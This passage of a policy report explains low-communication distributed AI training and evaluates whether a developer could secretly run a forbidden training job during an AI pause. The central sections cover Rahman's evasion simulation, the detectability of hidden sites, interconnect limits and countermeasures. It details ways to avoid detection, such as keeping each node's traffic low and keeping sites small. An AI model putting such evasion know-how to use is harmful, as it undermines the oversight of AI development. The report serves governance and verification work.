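Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M)/M

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

The outer learning rate η sets the size of the update. The term v is a running total of past changes, and μ, typically 0.9, sets how much of that total carries over to the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 2.00 and four replicas move it to 1.90, 1.94, 1.86 and 1.90. Plain averaging would set it to 1.90, a drop of 0.10. Momentum adds a running total of changes from earlier rounds, so the parameter would drop further if those rounds also lowered it. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, plain averaging performed poorly and this form of momentum gave the best results.

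If H is too large, the replicas drift apart and their average becomes less useful. In the same tests, raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 but made perplexity 2.9 percent worse. In Kryś and colleagues' example, exchanging updates every 500 steps would raise the share of time the chips spend computing from 6.25 percent to over 97 percent.

Each DiLoCo replica must hold the whole model, so the model's size sets a minimum size for each replica. The outer optimiser's data adds about two-thirds to the memory that ordinary training uses, unless the developer moves some of that data off the AI chips.

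Other methods are meant to remove that minimum. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model by splitting it among nodes and compressing the data passed between its layers by up to 100 times. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into separate objectives that fit on consumer hardware.

### Smaller messages and less waiting

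In the original DiLoCo, replicas exchange updates rarely, but they send everything at once and wait for the result. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), replicas exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, keep training while the data is in transit, and send each number in 4 bits instead of 32.

In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, these changes kept the chips computing 95 percent of the time on a link of a few gigabits a second, while ordinary data-parallel training needed about 300 gigabits a second. Spreading the exchanges out also makes the bursts of traffic smaller, and a network monitor might notice larger ones.

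Replicas can save more by sending only the largest changes. That hurt quality in Douillard and colleagues' tests, especially when they dropped values at random, whereas rounding to 4 bits did no measurable harm. A method called SparseLoCo limits the damage with error feedback, which means that each replica remembers what it didn't send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give these formulas:

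c = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

e ← βe + Δ − c

Δ is the replica's latest change, and e is the unsent remainder from earlier rounds. Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block, and Q rounds them, in this case to 2 bits. The replica sends the result, c. Because β is 0.95, old remainders shrink by 5% each round. If a parameter changes by 0.01 every round and the replica doesn't send it, the stored amount grows to 0.0195 in the second round and about 0.0285 in the third. Eventually it may be large enough to send.

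All these methods still require groups of chips to keep roughly in step, so one broken or slow group can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) presents a method that removes this requirement. Each group trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser can update the shared model after receiving pieces from just one group, but it waits briefly for others and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

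The team tested this with eight groups of Google chips of two types. The slowest was about 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the test added some further variation in speed. When the synchroniser waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With no wait, this rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy. A developer could therefore combine old and new chips, or add a site for a few hours when it would otherwise be idle.

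*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange in another way, by letting replicas agree only approximately. It reports large gains in computing time, with results comparable to or closely matching DiLoCo's.

### One exchange of a 72-billion-parameter model

At 2 bytes per parameter, one full update of a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 GB. Sending it in one direction at 100 megabits a second takes

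(144 × 10^9 × 8)/(100 × 10^6) = 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours

Lidin and colleagues report compressing the updates for their 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, more than 146-fold. Replicas send 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, or about 2 GB in total, which takes 2.6 minutes to send. Dividing 3.2 hours by 146 gives only 79 seconds, which is too low because the reported ratio only works out if the uncompressed values take 4 bytes each.

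The table combines these sending times with the pace of Covenant-72B, whose replicas trained for 20 minutes per 30 steps, or 40 seconds a step. It leaves out the time to download other replicas' updates.

| Exchange | Data sent | Time at 100 megabits a second | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 0.3 percent |
| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 9 percent |
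| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 63 percent |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes | 88 percent |

Compression lets the replicas exchange updates often enough to limit drift. But downloads become a problem as replicas are added, because each replica in Covenant-72B downloads every other replica's update. With 20 replicas, each downloads about 37 GB a round. With more than about 73, each would download more than the size of a full uncompressed update, so a run with many more replicas would have to combine the updates differently.

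### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested these methods in small controlled experiments and in a few larger runs over the internet. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) is the main controlled study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. The largest internet runs with published details are INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect organised, and Covenant-72B.

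Most of the FLOP figures below come from the formula 6ND. The communication savings are relative to exchanging full updates at every step.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | FLOP | Replicas | Communication saved | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 2.5 × 10^20 | 8 | 500-fold | Slightly better |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | About 400-fold | No matched comparison |
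| Streaming DiLoCo, January 2025 | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2 | 400-fold | Same loss |
| Scaling-law study, March 2025 | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2 or 4 | Over 100-fold | Loss 0.19 percent lower with 2, 0.29 percent higher with 4 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 | About 4,400-fold for uploads | No matched comparison |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 | About 100-fold | 69.8 against 70.1 on text tasks |

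The 2023 experiment started from a model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same total compute and number of steps. Ordinary training with that compute spread over eight times as many steps reached a better perplexity, 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long.

INTELLECT-1, the run mentioned earlier with 38 minutes between exchanges, was a much harder test that used groups of eight H100s connected over the internet. Each exchange took about eight minutes. Epoch AI considers the loss of quality modest because it judges the model to be about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model from around the same time that used similar compute.

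Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training more carefully by training models of nine sizes both ways. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) was 3.9 percent higher than ordinary training's for a 35-million-parameter model but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. Making up even that 1.1 percent would take about 26 percent more compute, based on the curve they fitted for ordinary training and assuming that data grows in step with model size.

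Epoch AI draws a less favourable conclusion from the same study. It estimates that moving from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that a run on 10,000 nodes might need six times the FLOP of a conventional run. Nobody has tested DiLoCo on anywhere near that many nodes, so the second figure is very uncertain.

DiLoCo also performed slightly better than ordinary training when Charles and colleagues used only one replica, a setup that saves no communication. The outer optimiser seems to help by itself, which may hide some of the performance lost by splitting a run. A conventional developer could adopt the same optimiser and regain some of its advantage over a distributed run.

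Covenant-72B is the best evidence that large models can train over the internet. Lidin and colleagues compare it with two conventionally trained models of similar size, LLM360 K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which both used more compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while K2 scored 65.5 and Llama 2 scored 65.6. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6 percent to K2's 82.9 and Llama 2's 84.3. The three models learned from different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of slow connections.

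Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* says people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. Towards the end of Covenant-72B's training, the loss stopped improving until the team reduced the outer learning rate.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication in this run took 70 seconds a round, leaving the chips computing 94.5 percent of the time, on connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures seem inconsistent, because at those speeds a 2 GB upload would take over two minutes and downloading 19 other updates would take ten. The figures would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. At the stated speeds, the chips would compute about 60 percent of the time, so the run would be slower but still feasible.

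Decoupled DiLoCo's main advantage is reliability. The team simulated the failures expected in a run on 1.2 million chips if each chip failed once a year. The system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips. The model trained in this test scored about as well as one trained without failures.

Researchers have trained the same model both ways with encouraging results, but no such comparison in the table used more than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than 10,000 times that. Charles and colleagues' results suggest that the methods work better as models grow, but nobody has published a comparison of this kind near frontier scale.

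### How Covenant-72B compares with frontier runs

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under half the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 used roughly 100 times as much compute as Covenant-72B by the earlier estimate, and Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much. The newest frontier runs are probably larger still.

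Even an open academic project is now training a model with about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion parameters per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Kryś and colleagues say a model may run 1,000 times for every update to its parameters. The nodes that generate attempts send back text and scores instead of gradients, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes. These nodes still have to receive new versions of the model, but in many systems they can keep working with a version several updates old while the next one arrives. In INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect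 run, more than 800 nodes contributed attempts. The generating nodes used about four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model, according to Epoch AI.

### One owner or many volunteers

The same methods can serve two very different kinds of project. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" only for runs in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites. They call a run "decentralised" if a community provides the chips and nobody coordinates it centrally.

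A paused developer that wanted to cheat would probably choose distributed training across its own sites, because it can trust them and keep the run secret. A volunteer project has to recruit in public, so verifiers could easily find out about it, but if it were fully decentralised, there would be no organiser whom a court could order to stop it.

Existing training runs over the internet fall in between. Prime Intellect approved the participants in INTELLECT-1, while anyone with the right hardware could join Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, with an average of about 17 per round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 20 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the proposed treaty would allow in one place without registration.

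Covenant-72B still depended on some central services. A validator checked whether participants' updates improved the model and chose which ones to use, to prevent anyone from earning rewards for copied or useless work. Participants exchanged the updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. A government could have ordered Cloudflare to close those accounts, although participants might then have moved to another provider. A developer using its own sites would not need the rewards or the public storage.

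### How fast internet-based runs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The largest internet runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

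Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, mainly because volunteer projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although many of those computers would have been poorly suited to AI training. Bitcoin's financial rewards have attracted far more hardware, about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

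Recent runs suggest slower growth than the long-term trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 15 months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind, but Epoch AI's range for earlier runs already reached 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A few runs can't establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect volunteers to catch up with the frontier soon.

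A developer with its own money can buy hardware instead of waiting for volunteers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that $31 million of unmonitored hardware would be enough to cross the EU's threshold.

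## Could many small unregistered sites carry out a forbidden run?

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced the $31 million estimate by simulating a developer that splits its chips into small nodes. Each node stays within the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's proposed treaty would let anyone keep without registration. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman concludes that such a network could exceed every compute threshold in current or proposed rules and produce frontier-level models. His results support the claim about thresholds much better than the claim about frontier-level models.

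### The evader in the simulation

Rahman's evader is a well-funded developer trying to pre-train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024. Its nodes have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second. The government is looking for the developer by monitoring internet traffic and power use, studying satellite and thermal images, and inspecting suspicious buildings. The simulation covers only pre-training because that phase needs the most communication.

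The run can last up to 740 days. That limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

If a training run takes longer than T, a developer that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. T, in years, is 1 divided by the sum of the growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI, each expressed as the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. At recent growth rates of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, T is 1/(0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, which would raise T to about two years.

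The results therefore apply better to a long international halt than to the pauses of 2026. A two-year run would be less than 6 percent complete when Anthropic's six-week delay ended.

### From raw compute to useful compute

Spreading a run over many nodes wastes some of the compute. Rahman estimates how much in two steps:

C_local = C_raw × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

C_quality = C_local × χ

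C_raw is the number of FLOP the chips perform. C_local is the compute that would achieve the same training in a single cluster. The three penalties in η are numbers between 0 and 1:

- η_H is the penalty for exchanging updates rarely. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging updates every 50 steps leaves about 91 percent of the compute.
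- η_comp is the penalty for compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the results of Covenant-72B, the large internet-based run described earlier.
- η_rep is the penalty for averaging many replicas that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is usually the largest loss.

A fourth penalty applies if a single copy of the model is too big for one node and has to span several.

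The last factor, χ, adjusts for a model that is too small for the amount of text it is trained on. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a given amount of compute produces the best model when the number of parameters and the amount of training text are in balance, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. A small node has too little memory for a very large model, so as the evader adds nodes, the extra compute goes into training a model of limited size on more text. This improves the model less than making it bigger would.

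In Rahman's results, the chips in the 34-node network perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP over two years. Rare exchanges and compression together cause a loss of only about 7 percent, but differences between replicas bring η down to 0.37, which leaves 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The model also trains on seven times the ideal amount of text for its size, so χ is about 0.63 and C_quality is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer with one ordinary cluster could train an equally good model with less than a quarter of the FLOP that the network uses.

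### Costs and node counts

The table gives Rahman's cheapest network for each target. The targets are in C_local. For the named models, the table uses published figures or Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute their developers used.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, limit in the proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
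| 10^25, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25, GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25, GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26, California SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Two nodes are enough to exceed the proposed treaty's FLOP limit, but this has little to do with distributed training. It is possible because hardware within the treaty's 16-chip limit can already come close to the FLOP limit. At the rate the simulator uses, a single node would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, four-fifths of the limit.

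Costs rise steeply further down the table. The network in the last row has about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days if they were in one building and ran at the training rate assumed earlier. If the distributed run takes the full two years, these figures imply that its chips spend more than nine-tenths of the time waiting for data. The value of η rises again in the last two rows because the replicas exchange updates every three steps and so stay similar, but η doesn't count the time they spend waiting.

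MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers describes these costs as unappealing but not prohibitive for a developer with a strong motive. That is fair for the upper half of the table, but few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on hardware in secret, and doing so would provide less than twice the quality-adjusted compute of the $441 million network.

### Breaking the law and reaching the frontier

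A compute threshold counts all the operations a developer performs, regardless of how efficiently they are used, so evasion is even cheaper than the table suggests. The EU's threshold applies to raw compute, and about 13 of the 34 nodes would supply enough to reach it in two years.

But a developer that breaks a pause presumably wants a better model than its rivals have, so only quality-adjusted compute matters. The $3.8 billion network ends up with 2.1 × 10^25 quality-adjusted FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The hidden model would be better than GPT-4 because training methods have improved since then, but rivals' models would benefit from better methods too.

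Grok 4's training run, still the largest known according to Epoch AI, used about 24 times the quality-adjusted total of Rahman's largest network. The leading models of 2026 may have used more. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* estimated about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming about 200,000 H100s trained it for three months. Another LessWrong estimate, in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 60 times the network's total. No developer or chip supplier has confirmed these numbers.

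A recent statement by Anthropic suggests that the hidden run could be closer to frontier models in compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that the statement covers most of the Claude models released this year, so Mythos and the related Fable models could still have used more. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used only about five times as much compute as the hidden run. If a paused frontier developer ran the hidden network, it could also use its own unpublished methods, so compute would be its only disadvantage.

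Rahman's claim about frontier models is therefore doubtful for the largest models of late 2026 and closer to the truth for the rest. It is weaker still if the pause binds only one company, because a two-year hidden run is useful mainly when everyone else has stopped too. If frontier training compute kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports, rivals would be using 25 times today's compute by the time the run finished.

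Better algorithms would make small hidden networks more dangerous over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The $3.8 billion network has about 16 times the quality-adjusted compute of the $1.6 million two-node network. The smaller network could therefore match what the larger one could achieve today in about two and a half years at the slowest estimated rate, or about eight months at the fastest, plus the time for the run itself. Barnett thinks compute rules would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. MIRI's treaty would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason.

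*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents as the strongest sceptical position in the literature the worry that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. By Rahman's figures, runs near 10^24 FLOP already appear to be undetectable in this way, but frontier runs do not.

### How far the simulator goes beyond the experiments

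Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The results extrapolate from these to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B is the largest real test. Rahman reports that it matched or exceeded the simulator's predictions, but it used less than half the compute of the smallest run in the table.

The two-node result is the most reliable because researchers have already trained models with two replicas, and its model is only slightly larger than Covenant-72B. The 4,706-node result is almost entirely extrapolation. The estimates are especially weak when each copy of the model spans several nodes, because the nodes must compress the data they pass between layers. With more pessimistic assumptions about that compression, and each copy split into eight parts, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes falls by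 49 percent.

Rahman considers the extrapolations cautious, and an independent estimate supports that. The simulator assumes that a 625-node run needs more than six times the FLOP of a conventional one, a loss that Epoch AI expected only at around 10,000 nodes. The adjustment for badly proportioned models is less certain in either direction. It is based on models trained with up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers often deliberately train small models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run, so a moderate excess of text hurts the evader less than χ implies. However, the largest run in the table uses 51 times the ideal amount.

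Other assumptions favour the evader. The simulator assumes unlimited high-quality text, but Rahman acknowledges that the largest runs would need more text than developers have so far gathered from the open web. Dividing the raw compute of the 10^26 run by six times its 180 billion parameters gives about 235 trillion tokens, nearly 16 times the 15 trillion in the earlier example. The evader would have to repeat much of its data, and the model would learn less from each repetition.

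The two-year limit matters even more. In six months the 34 nodes would do only a quarter of the work, so for the cheapest networks the table does not seem to support Rahman's claim that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, the developer would need a network about four times as fast, and the cheapest one that comes close costs $441 million. Any check that forces an evader to finish sooner is therefore valuable, even if it never finds a node.

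### Which countermeasures work against whom

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if a government implemented them. In this table, "companies" includes all non-state evaders, and "burden" means the downsides for people who are not secretly training anything.

| Countermeasure | Against companies | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
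| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Bandwidth caps would raise the evader's costs but are politically unrealistic. In the simulator, cutting each node's connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second, so a government would have to slow down nearly every household and business. If it exempted customers who pay for faster service, the evader could pay for it too, since each node holds nearly $1 million of hardware.

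Traffic monitoring fails because most traffic is encrypted and each node uses little bandwidth. An internet provider can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. A node in the 10^25 run needs less than 40 megabits a second, which looks like ordinary use. Barnett lists monitoring by internet providers as a possible fallback, but warns that competent evaders might get around it.

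A chip registry makes it harder for an evader to gather enough hardware in secret. Distributed training uses compute less efficiently than a conventional run, so it needs more chips, all of which must be unregistered. Rahman rates the registry as less effective against states, which can smuggle or make chips on a larger scale.

Using more sites makes whistleblower programmes more effective, because people must buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, and any of them could report the operation. Rahman recommends rewarding people who report forbidden training runs, based on the American securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. Rewards would do much less against a state, whose employees may have no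 safe way to contact a foreign authority.

Challenge inspections work better than the small size of each node suggests, because equipment and records at one site can lead inspectors to the others. Training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some nodes, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. Investigators can also trace the spending, since a private company in a market economy would find it hard to hide $441 million of chip purchases.

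These ratings are convincing for networks of hundreds or thousands of nodes. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, Rahman expected an evader to need tens of thousands of nodes and thought the evader was very unlikely to keep them secret. The later paper's figures are much lower. Two nodes could fit in two offices with a handful of trusted staff, and $1.6 million is an unremarkable purchase for a technology company. At that scale, only the registry has much chance of working, because it relies on counting chips, whatever the operation's size.

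### A memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes

The proposed treaty originally measured clusters only by computing speed. A group of chips with modest speed but a lot of memory could stay below the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman found that such groups suit an evader best, because a larger model reduces the penalties for many replicas and for bad proportions.

MIRI therefore changed the definition. A cluster now needs registration if it has more computing speed than 16 H100s or more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, than the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s. A hidden distributed run was already illegal, because the original text counted chips as one cluster if they were "networked to perform workloads together". But MIRI worried that this would be hard to prove, since the owner of a single small node could deny that it was part of anything larger. Under the new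 definition, an inspector who finds an unregistered node with too much memory can prove a violation without showing what it was connected to.

The limit also makes evasion harder by shrinking the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The evader can train this smaller model on far more text than is efficient or split a larger one across nodes, but both waste compute. Rahman estimates that matching the original model quality would take about five times as many nodes, and that a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50 percent more, or about $46 million. In its earlier summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly double.

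These gains apply only to the middle of the table. The networks for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use nodes with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the new limit doesn't change their cost or affect the cheapest way of breaking MIRI's own treaty.

The memory limit puts little burden for now on owners who have nothing to do with frontier training. Research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory, stay well below it. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has about 1,500 gigabytes, but it already needed registration because of its speed. As such servers become common, either limit will cover many more of these owners.

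If the memory threshold proves insufficient, Barnett suggests requiring smaller clusters to register, which would mean more intrusive tracking. Halving the minimum size for registration to eight H100-equivalents would raise the number of nodes needed for 10^24 FLOP from two to about four. The hardware would cost about the same, so the main benefit would be having a few more sites to find.

### Limiting communication between servers

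Registered data centres hold far more chips than an evader could easily hide, so a verifier also has to stop those chips from joining a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this by limiting traffic between chips. They would divide the chips into pods of around a hundred, with fast links inside each pod and much slower ones between pods. This is meant to make a large run take about 100 times longer.

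Training requires far more data traffic than answering users' questions, so an interconnect limit can be set between the two. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) works through the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, so exchanging them every 10 seconds requires about 134 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering users' questions with the same model produces at most about 720,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 100,000 times less.

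A prototype used two servers with two chips each. Software on each server recorded how much data passed between the servers and raised an alert when traffic was too high.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
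| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes a second |

A data-transfer limit of one megabyte a second separated training from inference in every test. DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still exceeded the limit. Loading a model onto the chips before use was the only permitted activity that did so. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either exempting rare transfers or having a server that the verifier trusts check each model first.

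This is encouraging evidence for a simple mechanism, but the test used only an 8-billion-parameter model and no compression, whereas the method behind Covenant-72B shrinks each exchange more than a hundredfold. Image generation also came close to the limit, so a verifier could not lower the limit much without disrupting some legitimate services. Nobody has tested the limit on a production cluster, where models span many servers and researchers run experiments that resemble neither ordinary training nor inference.

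The prototype's software also runs on the developer's own machines, so a dishonest developer could easily falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see it as a way for companies to build confidence within one country, not as a check between rival states. Around the same time, a group called Amodo built a version that enforces the limit in separate network hardware, which should be harder to tamper with.

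Even a secure limit would constrain reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because that phase consists mostly of inference.

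## Finding hidden data centres and untracked chips

A traffic limit restrains only the chips that a verifier already knows about. To find the rest, the verifier can search for the data centres themselves, or track chips from the factory and look for any that have gone missing. Smaller sites are harder to find, but their size doesn't make tracking harder, because a chip in a group of 16 is as easy to count as one in a group of 100,000, provided the tracking began before the chip left the factory.

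### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is often the best clue to a data centre when viewed from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. The power figures used earlier would put it at 14 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site would normally also have tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual.

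A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, cooled by the kind of packaged unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Infrared cameras can detect the waste heat, but factories and laundries give off heat too.

Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most shops and offices use much less after closing. But smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. The utility also has to cooperate, and an operator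 with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records.

Construction may be the most useful clue to a hidden data centre because it comes before any training. A large site needs permits, a power supply, transformers, chillers and hundreds of workers. Epoch AI found many of the data centres in its directory through permits and company documents, then checked them against satellite images. Smaller sites leave less of this evidence. Someone who puts 1,000 chips in an existing warehouse may need little more than an electrician and a delivery of ordinary cooling units.

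### Detectability by size

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted them by task: preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden sites. For each task, they asked whether the policies would still work as the amount of computing needed for a violation fell. They concluded that the policies for finding hidden sites would fail first.

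The table gives their ratings for a site that nobody has tried to hide.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No permission |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works in part | Fails | Access to airspace |
| Power records | Works | Works in part | Works in part | Fails | Help from utilities |
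| Documents, informants and other human sources | Works | Works | Works in part | Works in part | Varies |

These ratings are judgements, not the results of a field trial. The main test behind the satellite row used a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

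The number of candidate buildings also grows quickly as the power threshold falls. One estimate puts 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents. An inspectorate visiting five sites a day would take about nine months to visit 1,325 sites and more than 16 years to visit 30,000. These counts include only buildings already labelled as data centres, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest sites.

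Detection weakens at 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is a problem for a pause because a cluster of that size can reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty in three days. A site of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would need about a month. Smaller nodes can also work together, with the drawbacks described in the previous section.

### Hiding a site on purpose

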